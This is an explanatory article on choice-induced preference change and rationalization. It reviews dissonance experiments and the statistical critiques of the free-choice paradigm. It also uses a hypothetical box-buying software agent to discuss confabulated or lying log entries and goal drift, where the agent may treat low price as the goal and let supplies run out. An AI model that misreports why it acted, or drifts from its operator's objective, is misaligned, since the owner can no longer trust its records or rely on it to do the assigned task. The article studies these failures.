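# Choice-Induced Preference Change, Rationalization and Goal Drift

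## What it means for a choice to change a preference

Choice-induced preference change is a change in a person's preferences caused by the act of choosing. The usual view, in everyday life and in much of economics, is that people choose things because they like them. Since the 1950s, psychologists have argued that choosing a thing also makes people like it more, so that a person who picks one of two equally attractive records tends to think better of it afterwards. Rationalization is a related process in which a person constructs reasons for an act after doing it. Both subjects now interest people who build and study software agents, which are programs that act for a user over many steps, because these agents often record what they did and why and consult the notes later.

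Suppose a small factory uses an agent of this kind to buy cardboard boxes. The owner has told it to keep the packing line stocked at reasonable cost. Supplier A is cheaper, supplier B delivers faster, and the agent judges the two advantages to be equal. It picks A only because A is first in the list, but it writes "chose A for its price" in its log. A month later the boxes run low, and the agent reads the log before it buys again. What does it now prefer?

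The agent might give the second order to A in any of four cases. Perhaps nothing has changed, and it would take B if B came first this time. Perhaps it now ranks A above B. It may care more about price in general than before, in which case it could prefer a third, cheaper supplier to A. Or it may have lost sight of the packing line and now treat low spending as the point of the job.

The accident in the story matters because picking differs from choosing. In the 1984/85 yearbook of Berlin's Wissenschaftskolleg, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a bowl of apparently identical candies from which you may take only one. You would rather have one than none, but you have no reason to favour any particular candy. She called this picking, and kept the word choosing for cases in which a reason decides. The legal scholar Sunstein, in *Cass Sunstein: Picking vs. Choosing*, says the paper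 she wrote on the subject with Sidney Morgenbesser deeply influenced his work, and he thinks ordinary life is full of picking. The factory's agent picked, but its log entry describes a choice. A really was cheaper, which would have been a good reason to choose it, but B's speed counted for exactly as much.

Real ties are seldom this arbitrary. *The Construction of Preference*, by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes people who adjusted pairs of options until they found them equally valuable and later chose between them. They tended to take whichever option was better on the more important dimension. So if price matters most to the buyer, "chose A for its price" could be a fair account even though the buyer valued A and B equally. The supplier case stipulates that list order determined the choice. It is an extreme instance of a near tie, a choice between options so close in value that small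 accidents settle it.

### What a preference is, and why measures of it disagree

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It is an evaluation because it concerns value rather than fact. It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, unlike the claim that X is better than Y, and comparative because it relates X to Y, unlike the claim that X is good.

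Whether a program can have preferences is disputed. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, which people and perhaps higher animals have and machines lack, even if a machine's behaviour fits a preference ordering. Functionalists identify a preference by the part it plays in producing behaviour, including the behaviour of machines. A working definition that covers both people and programs is that a preference is a disposition to rank one option above another, whether or not the agent feels anything.

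One could go further and define preferences through choices alone, as the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. Economists have mostly not gone that far, and the supplier case suggests one reason for caution. Formal theories of choice describe an agent by the options it has not ruled out. An agent that is indifferent between the suppliers has the choice set {A, B}, and one that prefers A has {A}. In either case, a single purchase order lists one supplier. Anyone who sees only the orders cannot tell indifference from preference, and the agent is in the same position when it reads its own log.

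Observers never see the disposition directly, so they ask for ratings, rankings or choices, and the answers can disagree. Some of the disagreement is noise. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, point out that a rating varies at random from one occasion to the next, so two items may both get 7 out of 10 even though the person likes one somewhat more. Choices are noisy too. The formats also differ in what they can express. A rating scale allows ties, a ranking forces the person to put one of two equally liked items above the other, and a choice doesn't show how much more the person likes one item than the other.

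Some disagreements between measurements would remain even after noise had averaged out, and Slovic explains them with a comparison to weighing. You can find the heavier of two objects by putting them on the two sides of a pan balance, or by putting each in turn on a sliding scale and comparing the readings. Both methods give the same order for weight. But choosing between options, like using the balance, often gives a different order of preference from rating or pricing them one at a time, because each method prompts a different kind of thinking. Choosing favours the option that is better on what matters most, because that choice is easy to justify. Rating calls for a trade-off between amounts, and answering in money draws attention to whatever the options already express in money. The purchasing agent may therefore decide on price when asked which supplier it wants, but give speed more weight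 when asked to score each supplier out of ten.

Slovic concludes that people frequently construct preferences on the spot when options are complex or unfamiliar, whereas older theories assumed that they retrieved existing ones. Ariely and Norton (2008), in *How actions create--not just reveal--preferences*, add that people then mistake the result for a stable, long-standing preference. If they are right, some choices create a preference where none existed, so "change" is a slightly inaccurate word for what happens.

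### Revealing, changing and committing

A choice may simply reveal what the chooser already liked. Izuma and Murayama contrast "I choose it because I like it" with "I like it because I chose it". Only the second describes choice-induced preference change.

To test whether the choice changed the agent's preference or revealed it, we can ask whether the agent would now rank B above A if B had been first in the list. If so, the choice changed the preference, since the suppliers are the same in both cases. If the agent would have ended up favouring A regardless, it already favoured A before choosing. The test is hard to apply in practice because nobody can rerun a person's life with the list reversed. Psychologists usually measure the spreading of alternatives, which is the change in the chosen item's rating minus the change in the rejected item's, but they disagree about whether this measure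 can distinguish change from revelation.

A choice can also commit the chooser to a course of action without changing how it ranks the options. The factory might sign a year's contract with A, or set up its order forms around A's catalogue, so that switching to B costs extra. The agent then keeps ordering from A but likes it no better than before, and once the contract lapses it goes back to picking between the two. An agent may also commit itself without a contract, by resolving not to reopen a settled question.

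Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that we give reasons their weights by deciding: "Reasons do not come with previously assigned weights". This makes a decision something between a commitment and a change of preference. On his view, an agent that chooses A on price has thereby fixed how much price counts, and it would be odd for the agent to give price much less weight next month. The factory's agent never made such a decision, though its log entry is worded as if it had.

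### Honest explanation, lying, confabulation and rationalization

An honest explanation reports the actual cause of an act as far as the agent knows it, such as "A and B were tied, and A was first in the list." A lie gives a cause the speaker believes is false, in order to mislead someone. The agent would be lying if it knew that the list order had decided its choice but wrote "price" because the owner dislikes arbitrary decisions.

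Confabulation is sincerely explaining one's own act without giving its actual cause. Here the agent does not know that the order of the list affected its choice. It sees that A is the cheaper offer and sincerely writes "price" as its reason.

Rationalization means constructing, after an act, the beliefs and desires that would have made it reasonable, and then adopting them. The agent that wrote "price" concludes that it puts price first when buying, and buys accordingly from then on. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes this as rational action in reverse. A rational agent shoots a man because they believe he threatens their life and see no other way to stop him, whereas a rationalizer shoots him and then concludes that he was a threat.

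The cases that Cushman finds puzzling are those in which people come to believe the story they tell about their behaviour and revise what they want to match it. On his account, this constructs a new desire rather than uncovering an existing one. He separates these cases from two that are easier to explain. Sometimes people are only working out the hidden cause of their behaviour, as when someone notices her flushed cheeks and realises that she is falling in love. Sometimes they want to look good, as when someone says, "I ate that last cookie so that nobody else would feel awkward about it!" *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020), a reply in the same journal, argues that invention after the fact is not the typical form of rationalization, and that Cushman's account obscures some of the harm.

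Psychologists do not strictly separate confabulation from rationalization, and Cushman lists confabulation among the topics to which rationalization is central. The useful difference is that confabulation is a fault in an explanation, while rationalization changes what the agent goes on to believe and want. A confabulated reason that the agent soon forgets does not affect its later beliefs or desires.

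The log entry is the same four words and a letter whether the agent lied, confabulated or rationalized, so the agent cannot tell from the entry alone where the reason came from. Knowing the origin can matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Elijah Millgram's example of a car salesman who makes himself like the useless accessories he has to sell. After he loses the job, the dealer offers him a car loaded with them, but he does not act on his liking for them because he remembers how he acquired it. The factory's agent has the reason but does not remember its origin.

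### Liking, weights and goals

An agent that forms a new preference after reading its log may have changed in quite different ways. A common model in decision theory scores each option on several qualities, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the agent scores suppliers from 0 to 10 on price and on speed, and gives each quality a weight of one half. Supplier A gets 8 for price and 6 for speed, B gets 6 and 8, and both total 7. Then a third supplier, C, becomes available. It is very cheap and very slow, with 10 for price and 3 for speed.

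| State of the agent | A | B | C | It buys from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first purchase | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 | A or B, by accident |
| Likes A itself more, by 0.8 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | A |
| Weights price at 0.7 and speed at 0.3 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 7.9 | C |

An agent that has come to like A more and an agent that has come to care more about price both favor A over B by 0.8, so a choice between A and B can't distinguish them. Adding C can, because liking A more changes only how the agent values A, while a changed weight on price affects every later decision in which price matters, including decisions about things other than boxes.

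Some shifts involve neither. If the agent had forgotten that A was cheap and the words "for its price" reminded it, leaning towards A would be ordinary learning, a change in belief but not in the weights.

The final goal lies deeper, and the agent wants everything else for its sake. Here the final goal is to keep the packing line stocked at reasonable cost, and a low price is an instrumental goal, pursued because it helps. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) warn that agents may mistake an instrumental goal for the primary one, as if a researcher took the literature review to be the purpose of the project. If the purchasing agent made that mistake with price, it would let the boxes run out, because ordering nothing is cheapest. No reweighting of price against speed could produce that behavior.

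Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the objective that its user or operator gave it. Menon and colleagues define it by behaviour, so an agent has drifted when it stops following its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its input. Ranking A above B is therefore not goal drift as long as both suppliers serve the packing line equally well. Giving more weight to price is a borderline case, since the owner did ask for reasonable cost. It becomes drift when late deliveries start to stop the line.

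### How a language-model agent carries its past forward

Many current agents run on a language model, a program that takes a text as input and produces a continuation of it. The continuation depends on the input and on the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Ordinary use doesn't change the parameters, so a model that has just bought boxes from A keeps no record of the purchase and can get information about it only through its input.

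Within a single task, an agent's earlier choice affects its later ones through the text in the model's input. At every step, the software around the model gives it a growing transcript of instructions, actions, results and the model's own comments. While the transcript still includes the first purchase and the list of options, the agent could in principle notice that A was listed first. The model can also continue a transcript it didn't write. Menon and colleagues use this in a method they call context conditioning, in which they place a record of a weaker model's actions in another model's input and let the second model continue from there.

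However, inputs have a maximum length, and tasks end. To keep information beyond those limits, the agent writes notes to a file or database, and the software adds the relevant ones to later inputs. The factory's log works this way. A justification record is a stored note of what an agent did and why, which the agent can read when it decides again. Because these notes are short, one might record "chose A for its price" but omit the order in which the options were listed. Details can be lost in the same way when software condenses a long transcript into a summary.

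Retraining is the slowest way for choices to change a preference. Developers may train the next version of a model on transcripts of an agent's work, which does change the parameters. If the transcripts contain many purchases from cheap suppliers, each with price as the stated reason, the new version may lean towards cheap suppliers even without a log in its context.

How a preference was formed affects how it can be reversed. An agent that favours A only because of a line in its log becomes indifferent again if someone deletes the line, so the preference belongs to the model and its notes together. If the preference came from retraining, there is no line to delete, and developers have to train the model again to restore its indifference.

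## The free-choice experiment and the objection that it only reveals preferences

The first experiment on whether choosing changes a preference was Jack Brehm's doctoral project at the University of Minnesota. Brehm worked under Leon Festinger, a psychologist who had recently proposed that people feel discomfort when they hold inconsistent thoughts, and that they reduce it by changing one of them. Festinger called this discomfort cognitive dissonance. Someone who chooses a toaster over a radio still knows what was good about the radio, and that knowledge conflicts with her decision. Brehm predicted that she would come to like the toaster more and the radio less, and that the shift would be larger if she had liked the two almost equally beforehand.

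### Brehm's experiment

In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Brehm told 225 women, mostly second-year students, that they were doing consumer research for several manufacturers and would receive a product as payment. Each woman inspected eight products worth about $15 to $30: a coffee-maker, a sandwich grill, a toaster, a desk lamp, a stopwatch, a portable radio, a book of art reproductions and a silk-screen print. She rated each one by marking a line that ran from 1 (not at all desirable) to 8 (extremely desirable).

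Brehm then offered her a choice between two of the products. He said the pair came from a random list, but he had chosen it based on her ratings. One product was always something she had rated fairly high, at about 5, 6 or 7. The other was about half a point to one and a half points lower in a close pair, and two or three points lower in a distant pair. He put the product she chose in its box, tied it with string and placed it with her belongings, so she would believe it was hers.

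Next, each woman read four invented research reports, each listing good and bad points of one product. For about half of the women who had made a choice, the reports covered the two products in their pair, because Brehm expected new information to make the decision easier to justify. Finally, with the products out of sight, the women rated all eight again, on separate sheets to make it harder to copy their earlier answers. Brehm gave another 30 women, the control group, one product without offering a choice, to see whether merely owning something raises its rating.

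Written as a formula, the spreading of alternatives, or spread for short, is:

spread = (second rating of chosen item − first rating of chosen item) − (second rating of rejected item − first rating of rejected item)

If the chosen item's rating goes from 6 to 6.3 and the rejected item's from 5 to 4.4, the spread is 0.3 − (−0.6) = 0.9. This equals the gap between the two ratings after the choice minus the gap before it, or 1.9 − 1.

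Brehm corrected for regression to the mean before calculating his result. A very high rating is more likely to be slightly too high than slightly too low, so it tends to fall the second time, and a very low rating tends to rise. He estimated this effect from the products that were not part of a woman's choice and subtracted it from the changes he had measured.

| Pair | Did the reports cover it? | Women | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Spread |
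|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | No | 27 | +0.26 | −0.66 | 0.92 |
| Distant | No | 33 | +0.38 | −0.24 | 0.62 |
| Close | Yes | 27 | +0.38 | −0.41 | 0.79 |
| Distant | Yes | 30 | +0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The spread was significantly above zero in every group except the last. Close pairs spread more than distant ones, as Brehm had predicted, but the difference was significant only among the women whose reports covered the pair. The reports did not increase the spread. In the control group the rating of the gift fell by 0.40, exactly the drop expected from regression to the mean, so owning a product did not make it more attractive.

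Thirty of the women in Brehm's experiment happened to choose between two similar products, such as the toaster and the grill. Brehm analysed them separately to test whether people shift their ratings to escape the conflict of a hard choice. Among women whose two products had close ratings, those choosing between similar products were more likely to report some conflict (88 per cent, against 63 per cent of the others) but less likely to move their ratings in the predicted direction (27 per cent, against 59 per cent). Brehm took this as evidence that dissonance, rather than conflict, explains the shift, but only eleven women had chosen between similar products with close ratings, and the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

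That leaves 48 women who chose the product they had rated lower. Brehm excluded them from the main analysis.

### How fixed preferences can produce spread

Psychologists repeated and varied this procedure for fifty years and kept finding positive spread. Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the procedure would have produced positive spread even if nobody's preferences had changed.

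The argument needs three assumptions. First, on average, ratings match what a person feels. Second, people's choices depend at least partly on their preferences, so they pick the thing they prefer more often than not. Third, ratings are imperfect, because people rush, overlook things or are unsure. Chen and Risen think that almost every model of choice includes all three.

Suppose Jane and John both rank one art print 7th and another 9th out of fifteen. Jane then chooses the first print and John the second. Jane probably liked the first print more than John did all along, and John's initial ranking was probably a little off. If they rank the prints again, Jane will probably put the first print further ahead, and John will probably narrow the gap or reverse it. Both changes count as positive spread because both favor the print the person chose. The flaw in the design is that participants'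 own preferences, rather than random assignment, determine which print is chosen and which is rejected.

Numbers make the argument easier to check. Suppose that each item is truly worth either 6 or 8 to a person, with equal probability, and that her rating is always off by one point, up or down with equal probability. She rates two items, and both get 7. Each could be a 6 that she overrated or an 8 that she underrated. She now picks the item that is truly better, and flips a coin if they are equal. Four cases are equally likely:

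| First item is worth | Second item is worth | Chosen item is worth | Rejected item is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Her rating errors average out to zero, so her expected second ratings are also 7.5 and 6.5. The chosen item gains half a point and the rejected item loses half a point, which gives a spread of 1 even though her preferences haven't changed. An experimenter who compared this spread with zero would wrongly conclude that choosing had changed her mind.

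Chen and Risen's remedy is a control group that rates the items twice before choosing, known as the rate-rate-choose control. In the example, the choice and the second ratings both depend only on what the items are worth to her, apart from random error in the ratings, so the expected spread is the same whichever comes first. The item she will choose has an expected second rating of 7.5 and the item she will reject has 6.5, so the control group has an expected spread of 1 before anyone in it has chosen. If people who chose between the two ratings show a spread of 1.3, the choice can account for only 0.3 of it.

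The same argument applies when the chooser is not human. If the factory's purchasing agent scored its suppliers with some random error, and the owner asked it for scores, then a choice, then scores again, the scores would spread in the same way even if the agent kept no record of the choice.

Excluding people who choose the lower-rated item, as Brehm did, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the person in the example rated one item 9 and the other 7. The first must be worth 8, the maximum, but the second is equally likely to be worth 6 or 8. She picks the item she rated 9 if the other is worth 6, and flips a coin if it is worth 8. One person in four therefore picks the item she rated 7, and the experimenter drops her. (Brehm dropped 48 of the 195 women who made a choice, about a quarter.) Among the people who remain, the average gap between the second ratings is 1⅓ points. In a control group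 that rates twice without choosing, no one is dropped and the average gap is 1 point. So the choosers' average gap is a third of a point larger, although no one in either group has changed her mind.

Brehm looked at the 48 women he had left out and reported that excluding them could not explain his results, because their ratings had, if anything, also moved towards what they chose. But Chen and Risen would expect the same movement, since all 48 were in John's position.

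The same mistake is easier to see in an experiment with children and monkeys. In 2007, Egan, Santos and Bloom found three stickers that a four-year-old rated equally, let the child choose between A and B, and then offered the rejected B against C. Children took B 37 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for children whom the experimenters had handed A. The experimenters assumed that a child whose preferences had not changed would take B half the time, and concluded that rejecting B had made children like it less. But the child may have had slight preferences that the first measurement missed. There are six possible orders of preference for three stickers, and choosing A over B rules out the three in which B is above A. In two of the remaining three (A, C, B and C, A, B), the child prefers C to B. A child whose preferences never change should therefore take B about a third of the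 time, which is close to the 37 per cent observed.

Selinger and Tapp (2018), in *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm*, compare the error to the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which contestants ignore what the host's choice of door reveals. They say that a version of the experiment in which monkeys chose between M&Ms led to the error's discovery.

### Why hard choices spread more than easy ones

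Brehm found more spread for close pairs, as Festinger's theory predicts, and later researchers often relied on the same comparison. But fixed preferences produce the same pattern. A choice between two closely rated items adds information to the first ratings, while a choice between items rated far apart adds little because almost everyone picks the one they rated higher.

Izuma and Murayama used a computer simulation to show that ratings can spread apart after a choice even when preferences stay fixed. Each simulated participant had a fixed true preference for each of 80 items, rated them on a ten-point scale with random error, chose between pairs, again with some error, and then rated everything a second time. The simulation repeated an experiment with ten participants 10,000 times. When the two items in a pair had identical first ratings, their second ratings spread apart, while pairs that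 combined an attractive item with an unattractive one showed no noticeable spread.

The simulation also matched a more specific prediction of dissonance theory. Giving up something attractive should cause discomfort, and so should accepting something unattractive. So if both items are attractive, most of the spread should come from a fall in the rejected item's rating, and if both are unattractive, most should come from a rise in the chosen item's rating. The simulated participants showed both patterns, though they had no discomfort to reduce. Regression to the mean can explain this. Two items with very high ratings were probably both rated too high by chance, so both ratings tend to fall the second time, which adds to the rejected item's loss and cancels some of the chosen item's gain.

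The amount of false spread depended on the error at each stage. More error in the choice reduced it, because a random choice carries no information about preferences. More error in the ratings increased it at first and then reduced it. This matters for studies that compare groups. Several researchers have found less spread among Japanese than among North American participants when people choose for themselves. Chen and Risen point out that the same difference would appear if Japanese participants ranked things more consistently, or if personal taste guided their choices less. Izuma and Murayama think such findings have a fair chance of holding up, but they say researchers need to repeat them with a proper control.

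Easy choices can even produce negative spread. In the 6-or-8 example, ratings can only be 5, 7 or 9, so it is possible to work through every pair:

| First ratings of the two items | Share of all pairs | Expected spread with fixed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Both 7 | 1/4 | +1 |
| Both 9, or both 5 | 1/8 | 0 |
| One 7, the other 9 or 5 | 1/2 | 0 |
| One 9, the other 5 | 1/8 | −2 |

The last row is the easy choice, between an item she rated 9, which must be worth 8, and an item she rated 5, which must be worth 6. She picks the better one, and the gap between the ratings shrinks from four points to two. The average spread over all pairs is ¼ × 1 − ⅛ × 2 = 0.

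Selinger and Tapp proved that if people's preferences don't change, the average spread is always zero when the experimenter picks the pair at random. They begin with two objects fixed in advance, say a hairdryer and a toaster. A person ranks all the objects twice, and because her preferences don't change, the two rankings are independent draws from the same distribution. Swapping the rankings therefore cannot change the expected spread. But the spread is the gap between the two objects in the second ranking minus the gap in the first, so swapping the rankings also reverses its sign. The expected spread must equal its own negative, which means it is zero.

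Since this holds for every pair of objects, it holds for a pair drawn at random. It also holds if the experimenter draws two positions at random, such as 4th and 11th, and offers the objects the person ranked there, because picking random positions from a ranking is the same as picking random objects. The proof does not cover the usual experiment, in which every participant chooses between, say, her 7th and 9th items. In that case only the first ranking determines which objects are in the pair, so the two rankings are no longer interchangeable.

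To show how the positives and negatives balance, they calculated the expected spread for every pair of positions in a ranking of twelve objects. Their imaginary subject starts from her true ranking and makes a random number of swaps between neighbouring objects. The expected spread is +0.704 places for the objects she ranked 6th and 7th, +0.384 for the 5th and 7th, +0.019 for the 4th and 9th, and −1.031 for the 1st and 12th. The values for all 66 pairs add up to zero.

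An experimenter could therefore do without a control group by drawing a new pair of positions for each participant and treating an average spread above zero as a sign of real change. But many participants would then face easy choices, where dissonance theory does not predict any change. The rate-rate-choose design also has a drawback, because splitting the participants into two groups and comparing them doubles the standard error, a measure of the result's uncertainty.

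*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) showed that Chen and Risen's theorem, that fixed preferences always produce positive spread on average, is false. Chen and Risen's proof assumes that the expected gap between the second ratings equals the gap between the first. But if an experimenter picks two items because their first ratings are two points apart, some of that gap is probably error, so it tends to shrink in the second ratings. Alós-Ferrer and Shi built a model that satisfies all three assumptions and gives negative spread in that case. They also proved that the spread is always positive when the first ratings are identical, as with the two items rated 7.

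They conclude that the older experiments are still informative. They argue that if these experiments had measured only a statistical artefact, researchers should have reported negative spread fairly often, unless journals were not publishing such results. The argument has some force, but they acknowledge that experiments inspired by dissonance theory mostly use close pairs, for which the artefact is positive. Negative spread also appeared in Brehm's original experiment, where women given distant pairs and relevant reports had a spread of −0.37. This became +0.11 only when he subtracted regression to the mean.

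### Experiments that correct for the problem

Chen and Risen tested their control on 80 students at the University of Chicago, who ranked fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th before the second ranking, and the other half, the control group, chose after it. The spread was 2.20 places for those who chose first and 1.75 for the control group, a difference that chance could easily produce. Chen and Risen also analysed the data by Brehm's method, dropping the 12 students in the choose-first group who had picked their 9th-ranked print and comparing the other 28 with the whole control group. That difference was statistically significant, so Brehm's method would have led them to report an effect that the better comparison did not show.

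Perhaps the choice had not mattered enough to the students, who had each made twelve choices expecting to get only one of the chosen posters. In a second experiment, Chen and Risen told each of 100 students that they would definitely receive the poster they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose before re-ranking and 0.94 for the control group. A difference this large would arise by chance about six times in a hundred, just missing the conventional cut-off of five. Even if the difference is real, almost half of the spread in the first group would have appeared without a prior choice.

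In a 2010 brain-imaging study, Izuma and other colleagues also found more spread after a real choice than in a rate-rate-choose condition. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain area associated with reward, followed the same pattern. The difference in ratings was significant only by a one-tailed test, which is more lenient because it looks for a difference in just one direction.

The rate-rate-choose control leaves some problems unsolved. Selinger and Tapp note that choosing may make people think harder about the two items. Their second ranking of those items would then contain less error than the control group's, and the two groups could differ in spread even though nobody's preferences had changed. With amounts of error that Selinger and Tapp consider realistic, the resulting bias was only 0.01 places, compared with 0.14 for a design that tests every pair of positions without a control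 group. People might also remember what they chose and arrange their second ranking to match it, which would be an effect of memory rather than dissonance.

Another way to correct for the problem is to use a choice that cannot reveal preferences. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) asked people to rate holiday destinations and then choose between pairs that supposedly flashed on a screen for two thousandths of a second. The screen actually showed strings of nonsense letters. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked, but their ratings did not change when a computer made the decision for them. The result is again significant only by a one-tailed test. But the design gives strong protection against Chen and Risen's objection, because participants' tastes could not have guided a choice between meaningless strings.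 It also comes closest to the purchasing agent's first order, which was decided by something irrelevant but recorded in the log as a choice.

Egan, Bloom and Santos used a similar method in 2010 to answer the objection to their earlier work on children and monkeys. The children chose without knowing what the objects were, and the monkeys only seemed to choose, since the experimenter had already decided what they would get. Izuma and Murayama consider this a sound way to deal with the objection, but they are not convinced by the way the result was measured. The experimenters tested the children's new preferences with a second blind choice, which reveals no more about preferences than the first. The monkeys made ten ordinary choices afterwards, and if choosing alters preferences, each of these could have altered them again.

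Carlos Alós-Ferrer and three colleagues took a third approach in 2012, which they called implicit choice. They looked for two items, a and b, that a person had rated equally. They offered a against something she had rated higher, and b against something she had rated lower, so that she would probably reject a and choose b without ever choosing between the two. If choosing changes preferences, her rating of b should then rise relative to her rating of a.

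Izuma and Murayama identify a weakness in the method. When a person did not choose as expected, the experimenters left out that set of items, so they were selecting by choice again. Someone who really likes a may well pick it over the higher-rated item, and the analysis would then exclude her case. However, the experimenters repeated the analysis with every set included, and b still rose relative to a. This second analysis avoids the bias but cannot show how big the effect is, because it counts some items as chosen that the person had rejected.

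### How large the effect is

Cohen's d lets researchers compare results across experiments by expressing differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A 2011 meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found a d of 0.61 across 18 free-choice studies, but it did not correct for the information that choices reveal about existing preferences. Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies that did and found a d of 0.26, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. The four were Chen and Risen's two experiments, the brain-imaging study and the blind choice between holiday destinations. None was conclusive alone, but their pooled effect was clearly above zero.

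Much more evidence has accumulated since those four studies. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 studies, with 2,191 participants, that used a corrected version of the experiment. They found an effect size of d = 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49. Several methods of analysis supported the result, and they found no evidence that publication bias had produced it.

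The two corrected estimates are compatible, since 0.40 lies within the wide interval around 0.26. The larger one deserves more weight because it draws on over ten times as many studies. It is about two thirds of the uncorrected 0.61, which suggests the older literature overestimated a real effect. Pooling cannot remove a bias that many of the studies share, such as the more careful thinking that a choice may prompt. But blind-choice experiments do not have that bias, and they also suggest a real effect.

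Even when the average effect is real, an individual's score is not a reliable measure of how much that person's preferences changed. Izuma and Murayama estimated from the brain-imaging study's data that a person's spread in an uncorrected experiment accounts for only about 28 per cent of the variation between people in real preference change. Most of the differences between people's spreads therefore reflect something other than preference change.

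## Why choosing might change what one likes

In the corrected experiments, people's own choices still seem to have a modest effect on their preferences, and psychologists have offered four main explanations for it. The explanations differ on when the change happens, whether discomfort has to drive it, and whether an accidental choice would change a preference as much as a considered one. The last question matters for the purchasing agent, whose first order was accidental.

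### Reducing discomfort

Festinger's theory, published in full in 1957, starts from pieces of knowledge that bear on one another. Two such pieces are consonant if they fit together and dissonant if they clash (Cho, 2024, *A Review of Studies on the Neurocognitive Mechanism of Choice-Induced Judgment Change*). The more dissonance there is, the harder people try to reduce it. Festinger expressed the amount of dissonance as a ratio, the dissonant pieces divided by all the relevant ones, with important pieces counting for more.

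Suppose six equally important facts bear on the decision of the woman who took the toaster and gave up the radio. Three support it and three count against it, so the ratio of dissonant facts to all the facts is 3/6. She can't easily undo the choice, since the toaster is already in its box, but she can reconsider the facts. If she decides that she would never have carried the radio around anyway, one dissonant fact drops out and the ratio falls to 2/5. If she then notices that the toaster is easy to clean, she gains a consonant fact and the ratio falls to 2/6. The first step lowers her opinion of the radio and the second raises her opinion of the toaster, so her ratings spread apart as a by-product of relieving her discomfort.

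The most famous test of the theory involved a lie rather than a choice between products. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) studied how people's private opinions change when they say something they don't believe. Each participant spent an hour on dull tasks, such as filling a tray with spools and emptying it again. The experimenter then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to stand in for an absent assistant and tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. A control group did only the tasks. Later, an interviewer who seemed to have no connection with the experiment asked everyone to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

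| Group | Mean rating of the tasks |
|---|---|
| Did the tasks only | −0.45 |
| Told the lie for $20 | −0.05 |
| Told the lie for $1 | +1.35 |

(The online textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance* gives −0.50 for the $20 group, which looks like a misprint. Either number is close to the control group's.)

Twenty dollars was a lot of money in 1959, so people paid that much had an obvious reason for lying. People paid $1 did not, and the thought that the tasks were dull conflicted with the knowledge that they had told someone the tasks were fun. They could not take back what they had said, but they could decide that the tasks had not been so bad. If larger rewards made people like the tasks more, the $20 group would have given the highest ratings. Psychologists call this procedure induced compliance. A recent multi-laboratory test, covered in a later section, makes the finding look less secure.

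In Festinger's theory, discomfort drives the change, so the change should stop if people blame the discomfort on something else. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave a harmless pill to students who then wrote an essay against their own opinion. Students who expected the pill to make them tense barely changed their opinion, while those who expected it to relax them changed theirs more than usual.

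Cho describes a brain-imaging version of the dollar experiment that Vincent van Veen and colleagues ran in 2009. They asked people in an uncomfortable scanner to say they were enjoying it, supposedly to reassure a nervous patient in the waiting room. People who did this without pay later viewed the scan more favorably than people who were paid. Their opinions also changed more if the anterior insula, a region that often responds to unpleasant emotion, had been more active while they gave the false answers. This fits Festinger's theory, but a correlation cannot show that the unpleasant feeling caused the change.

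It is less clear why people would have such a mechanism. Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, point out that people who strengthen a weak belief merely because they acted on it become overconfident without learning anything. One answer comes from Eddie Harmon-Jones's action-based version of the theory, in which clashing thoughts are unpleasant because they push people towards different actions, and resolving the clash helps a person carry out one of them. In 2015 Harmon-Jones and colleagues found that people who sat up during an experiment changed their preferences and people who lay on their backs did not, perhaps because lying down makes people less ready to act. Cho doubts that the action-based version can explain preference change after choices that people make only in their heads.

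### Inferring a preference from an act

Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 that discomfort isn't needed to explain the change. In his self-perception account, people often don't know exactly what they feel, so they work it out as an outside observer would, from what they did and the circumstances. An observer who hears someone praise a task for $20 learns little about the speaker's opinion, because the money explains the praise. If the pay is only $1, the observer may conclude that the speaker means it, and Bem claimed that the speaker reaches the same conclusion. When he described the experiment to people who had not taken part, they guessed the pattern of ratings that participants had given. On this account, a woman in Brehm's study who rates the toaster again recalls that she picked it and infers that she likes it better than the radio.

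If Bem is right, an act should change a preference only when an observer could learn something about that preference from the act. Nakamura and Kawabata's 2013 experiments, also covered in Cho's review, come close to testing this. They flashed pairs of faces for a hundredth of a second, too briefly for people to see them, and asked for a choice. When people had tried to choose the face they preferred, they later gave higher ratings to the faces they had supposedly chosen. When they had tried to choose the rounder face, their ratings did not change. Bem's account predicts both results, because choosing a face for its roundness is not evidence of liking it. However, ratings also stayed the same when people had tried to choose the face they liked less, although an observer would have inferred dislike from that choice.

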